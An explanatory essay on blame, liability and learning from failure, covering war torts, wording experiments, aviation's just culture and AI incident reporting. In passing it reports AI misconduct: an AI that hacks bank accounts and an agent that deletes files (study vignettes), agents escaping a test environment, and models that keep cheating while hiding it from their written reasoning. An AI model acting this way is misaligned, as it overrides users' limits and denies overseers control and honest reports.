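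The new EU directive shifts the burden of proof toward the producer in product claims. A court must presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and the recitals extend this presumption to products that lack the logging required by law. Subpostmasters couldn't have used the directive for most of their losses, which were financial, but a similar rule would have put the Post Office at a legal disadvantage if it failed to disclose Horizon's bugs.

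### Military strikes and "war torts"

Victims of military strikes rarely get as far as arguing about defects or negligence. US law allows many lawsuits against the government over its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise in foreign countries and claims that arise from wartime combat. Other lawsuits fail because judges regard targeting as a matter for the elected branches. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit for that reason by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a drone strike, although the relatives wanted only a declaration that the strike was unlawful.

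Suing the manufacturer hasn't worked either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, had worked as designed and had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because they arose from combat, so no court decided whether the system's displays were defective.

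Families of the children killed in Minab would face the same obstacle if they sued Palantir in the United States. The EU directive does not explicitly exclude military products, but it covers only products put on the market or into service in the EU. The families might still receive a voluntary condolence payment.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who grouped the Minab strike with those in Kunduz and Kabul, proposes a way to fill this gap. In *War Torts* (2022), she argues for an international system under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. The system would resemble no-fault product liability and would supplement the existing rules on war crimes and unlawful attacks.

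Her proposal works well where the cause is disputed, because payment would no longer depend on what officials called the event. The families of the people killed in the Nuseirat water queue would not have to show whether a munition malfunctioned or the strike's planners were careless. The state would also pay for deaths that it expected and accepted, such as those of civilians living near a target, even though no inquiry into errors would count them.

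A claimant would still have to prove who fired the weapon and that the dead were civilians. The US military rejected many claims because its own logs or video were missing, and a state that had to pay for every credible claim would have even more reason to reject them. War torts would therefore need an independent body to decide claims, and preferably a rule like the EU's that would resolve doubts against a state that couldn't or wouldn't produce its strike records.

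It is also doubtful that the payments would change behaviour much. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranians on Flight 655 $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for everyone else, without admitting liability. At those rates, compensation for the 123 children and 34 adults whom Airwars identified in Minab would total at most about $29 million, or roughly twice that after inflation. A single Tomahawk missile costs about $2 million. The compensation would matter a great deal to a family in Minab, but the total would be a small part of the cost of a campaign that hit 5,500 targets in its first 12 days.

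Larger payments would give commanders a stronger reason to check their targets, but would make states less willing to join. No state has adopted the proposal. A government that paid without a finding of fault could leave an outdated target in its database, so the system would prevent more deaths if states had to publish the cause of each death they paid for.

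## Blame, reporting and learning from failure

Critics of the word "error" assume that it reduces blame. Its defenders often agree, and add that less blame leads people to report more and institutions to learn more. Researchers have tested parts of both claims.

### Wording and blame after road crashes

The closest evidence on wording comes from road safety, where campaigners have long objected to the word "accident". In 2019 Goddard and colleagues gave each of 999 people one of three news reports about a driver who had killed a pedestrian. According to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*, the first report described an "accident" in which a car struck a pedestrian in dark clothing. The second described a "crash" in which a driver struck a pedestrian. The third added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths, fast traffic and a lack of streetlights.

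Readers of the first report were the most likely to blame the pedestrian. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, puts the fall in victim blame between the first and second reports at 30%, without specifying whether that means percentage points. The new wording did not increase support for changes to the road, which about 85% of both groups favoured, compared with 93% of people who read the extra paragraph.

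Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025, *Language Matters*) repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, who divided responsibility for a fictional death between the driver, the pedestrian and other factors.

| Version of the report | Driver | Pedestrian | Other | Readers who wanted no penalty for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accident", with the focus on the victim | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% | 22.2% |
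| "Collision", with the focus on the driver | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, with facts about the road | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% | 11.5% |

The change in wording led readers to assign the driver 4.6 percentage points more of the responsibility. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of about 0.2). The third version had a larger effect, but it also changed the evidence. It added that the street had no crossing and that drivers often broke the speed limit there, and it left out a claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian.

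Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word "accident", because the researchers also changed verbs and sentence subjects. In the German questionnaire, they used "accident" when asking all three groups about responsibility. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola acknowledge earlier research suggesting that the English word has less influence than its critics think on whether people see a crash as preventable.

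### Blame when an algorithm is involved

Most experiments on AI vary who caused a harm rather than what the harm is called. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a company that hired almost no women because its first screening stage gave them low ratings. Participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had done the screening. Among the 770 people in the main comparison, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the person (d = 0.42). The first 240 participants had not shown a statistically significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Five further studies found the same pattern, with effect sizes from 0.26 in a large British sample to 0.80.

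The researchers say the gap arises because people are less inclined to think that an algorithm is motivated by prejudice. In another experiment, some participants read that the algorithm came from a software company known for hostility to women. Their outrage was almost the same as that of participants who read about a human culprit (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale). The first group may simply have disliked the company, but the result suggests that the gap can close once people hear who built the system.

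Bigman and colleagues also asked men whether the hiring company was legally liable. The 225 men included in the analysis rated its liability at 49 out of 100 on average if an algorithm had discriminated and 67 if a person had (d = 0.61). However, the question concerned *intentional* discrimination, which requires a prejudiced motive. Participants who gave the algorithm's owner a lower rating may have been applying the law correctly, and their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge negligence or product defects.

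*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording alone. Participants read articles that described AI either in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical terms. They then ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference. A separate group changed their views after reading warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, so the method could detect a shift. These results weaken the worry that phrases such as "AI gone rogue" transfer blame to the machine, though participants read general explainers once rather than years of headlines about particular incidents.

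Findings from other studies differ on whether people blame the machine or the person working with it. In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, participants judged mistakes by two-member teams at a bank, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Across four studies of 296 to 602 people, participants held the human 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person (d = 0.24 to 0.71). They did so even when they imagined being that human. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and every study was set at a bank.

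By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a user who asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks bank accounts to do so. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The two findings are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have chosen the harmful act. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the bank's AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, whereas the hacking AI had picked its own method.

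An AI system can't be a defendant, so a court has to assign any blame placed on it to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a scam that used a cloned voice or an AI agent that deleted business files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

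One participant had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, when the AI could no longer be blamed, the same person gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. How common such shifts were depends on how the AI's share should have been redistributed. If the company should have absorbed all of it, some went to the victim or user instead in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, the victim or user received more than a proportional increase in 27% of those answers. No comparison group answered twice without the explanation, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

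Real courts and official investigators may behave quite differently from the participants in these experiments, who read short texts and answered alone. Jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate. An agency such as the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, spends months with logs and witnesses and has its own rules for naming causes. None of the researchers described the same AI failure as an error to some people and a violation to others, so the effect of those two words is still unknown.

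### Why safety programmes protect people who report

The argument for protecting people who make honest errors begins with the premise that people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. Others can't learn from a hidden mistake, so someone will probably repeat it. If protection leads people to disclose their mistakes, it should prevent some repeats.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

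The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports a breach of the rules within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, on these conditions:

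- The breach was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The immunity covers only the penalty, so if the FAA learns of the breach from another source, it can still put a violation on the pilot's record.

These limits reflect the idea of a just culture, a safety policy that protects people who report honest errors but not those who act recklessly. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the term in the 1990s, recommended asking whether other people with the same training might well have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person leaves the next exposed to the same conditions. Uber's reviewers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule before the crash in Tempe, so the test would have pointed to a problem with the job as well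 as the driver. Staff have little reason to trust the promise of protection, though, if the manager who designed the job also decides what counts as reckless.

Aviation also separates safety investigations from legal ones. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame should be separate. Witnesses can then speak more freely, and investigators can recommend a change without proving that anyone breached a duty. Claimants in American courts can still use the factual reports by the NTSB's investigators as evidence.

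### Evidence from aviation and medicine

Protection from punishment seems to increase reporting. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until a 2001 law made their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for most mistakes. The following year they filed more than 900. However, the same law also made failing to report an offence, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone.

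It is harder to show that reports prevent deaths. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while a joint government and industry team used safety data to choose which hazards to tackle. Better warning systems and training also contributed, and no one can isolate the effect of pilots' reports.

Hospitals have had more trouble with reporting. In 2012 federal inspectors found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Hospitals said that in roughly six cases in ten, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. They gave this explanation more often than fear. A just culture makes people less afraid to report errors, so it wouldn't have helped staff recognise them.

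Hospitals can also work on safety for years without becoming measurably safer. Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state they chose for its active efforts to improve patient safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant improvement between 2002 and 2007.

A project in Michigan's intensive care units did much better. It treated bloodstream infections from catheters, which had been a familiar complication, as preventable. More than 100 units counted the infections in the same way, followed a short checklist and regularly received their own results. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4. The project had no control group, but the fall was large and fast. Staff knew what to count and what to do about it, which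 simply asking them to report errors does not guarantee.

### What has to happen after a report

Less blame produces more learning only if at least three conditions hold. Protection from blame must cover the people who report, not the organisation they work for. Someone must record causes in a form that others can compare. Someone must also be obliged to act on the findings.

The first condition is the most open to dispute, because companies hide errors for the same reason pilots do. But a company sets the budget, the staffing and the error rate, and it profits from the risk. If its reports can never be used against it, it has less reason to change those choices. A law can also require a company to keep records and punish it for concealment, which is much harder to do with one person's memory of a slip.

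Liability does not always prevent candour. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospitals were at fault. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in the state, and the figures don't measure harm, but the hospitals admitted errors and paid compensation without an increase in lawsuits.

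If the second condition fails, an institution can be lenient and still learn little. For example, the US military disciplined nobody in the cases covered by its files on Iraq and Syria, and it left the fields for recording causes mostly blank.

NASA's space shuttle programme shows that an organisation can report failures without blame and still not learn from them. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights for which there were pictures. Engineers recorded the damage and had no need to hide it. But managers came to class foam strikes as "in-family", meaning a known problem they believed they understood. This label put no blame on anyone, but it helped make a warning look like routine maintenance. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers assigned a study of the cause and let the next flights go ahead before it was finished. In January 2003 foam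 punctured the wing of *Columbia*, and the seven astronauts died on re-entry.

Aviation can fail in the same way. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB reported that in about the preceding three years, helicopters and commercial aircraft near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data to see the danger but left the helicopter route where it was.

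### Accidents that reports may not prevent

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents challenges the whole argument. If small faults can combine in ways that operators don't understand at the time, the next accident may involve a new combination, so even a perfect record of past accidents might not help. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that the usual remedies also conflict. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, but they also need tight central coordination when trouble spreads quickly from one part to another.

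Williams and Yampolskiy cite researchers who point out that Perrow's theory leaves out time. If an accident is inevitable only over a period much longer than a system's working life, its inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes". Reports of small departures from procedure could help extend the time before an accident by showing managers where daily practice has begun to drift.

Perrow argued that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because their inevitable accidents would be too terrible to accept. On that view, responsibility for a normal accident lies with the people who decided to run the system, even if no operator could have stopped the accident.

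His theory also fits some AI failures much better than others. Trading programs that react to one another within milliseconds could produce a combination of events nobody has seen before. But police officers have repeatedly arrested people based on false face recognition matches, and Michigan's fraud system applied the same bad averaging rule thousands of times. Reports of the early cases could have prevented many of the later ones if someone had been required to read them.

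### Near misses and investigators for AI

Near misses are useful because they reveal a danger before anyone has died and people have to defend what they did. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, though other high-risk fields routinely collect them. Companies can't rely on automated monitors alone to do this. In one analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI.

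Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a common reporting template. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase for mandatory reports of both harm and near misses, with standard entries for severity, technical data, the people affected and the context. Standard entries would make causes somewhat easier to compare. Mandatory reporting would also cover cases like the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026, which state laws arguably did not require the company to report.

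Protections for people who report AI failures are at an early stage. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic dangers. Neither measure would do much to protect a caseworker who reports that a benefits system keeps wrongly accusing people.

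Investigators would also need evidence that companies now keep to themselves. Sidhu and colleagues include an agent's activity logs in this evidence, along with records of who approved a system and which risks the organisation had accepted. Those records would let an inquiry look beyond the model. Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model penalised for reasoning about how to cheat on a task may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Developers who want honest records therefore have a reason not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

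The AI Incident Database took aviation as its model but, as Richards and colleagues point out, it lacks specialists like those who investigate plane crashes. Companies' own accounts have not filled the gap. Only 5.8% of the incidents added after the database's editors began seeking companies' responses had any tagged response.

Britain has gone further for one kind of AI. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027. The inspectors will cover only vehicles, so someone arrested after a false face recognition match will still depend on a lawsuit, a complaint or a journalist to find out why.
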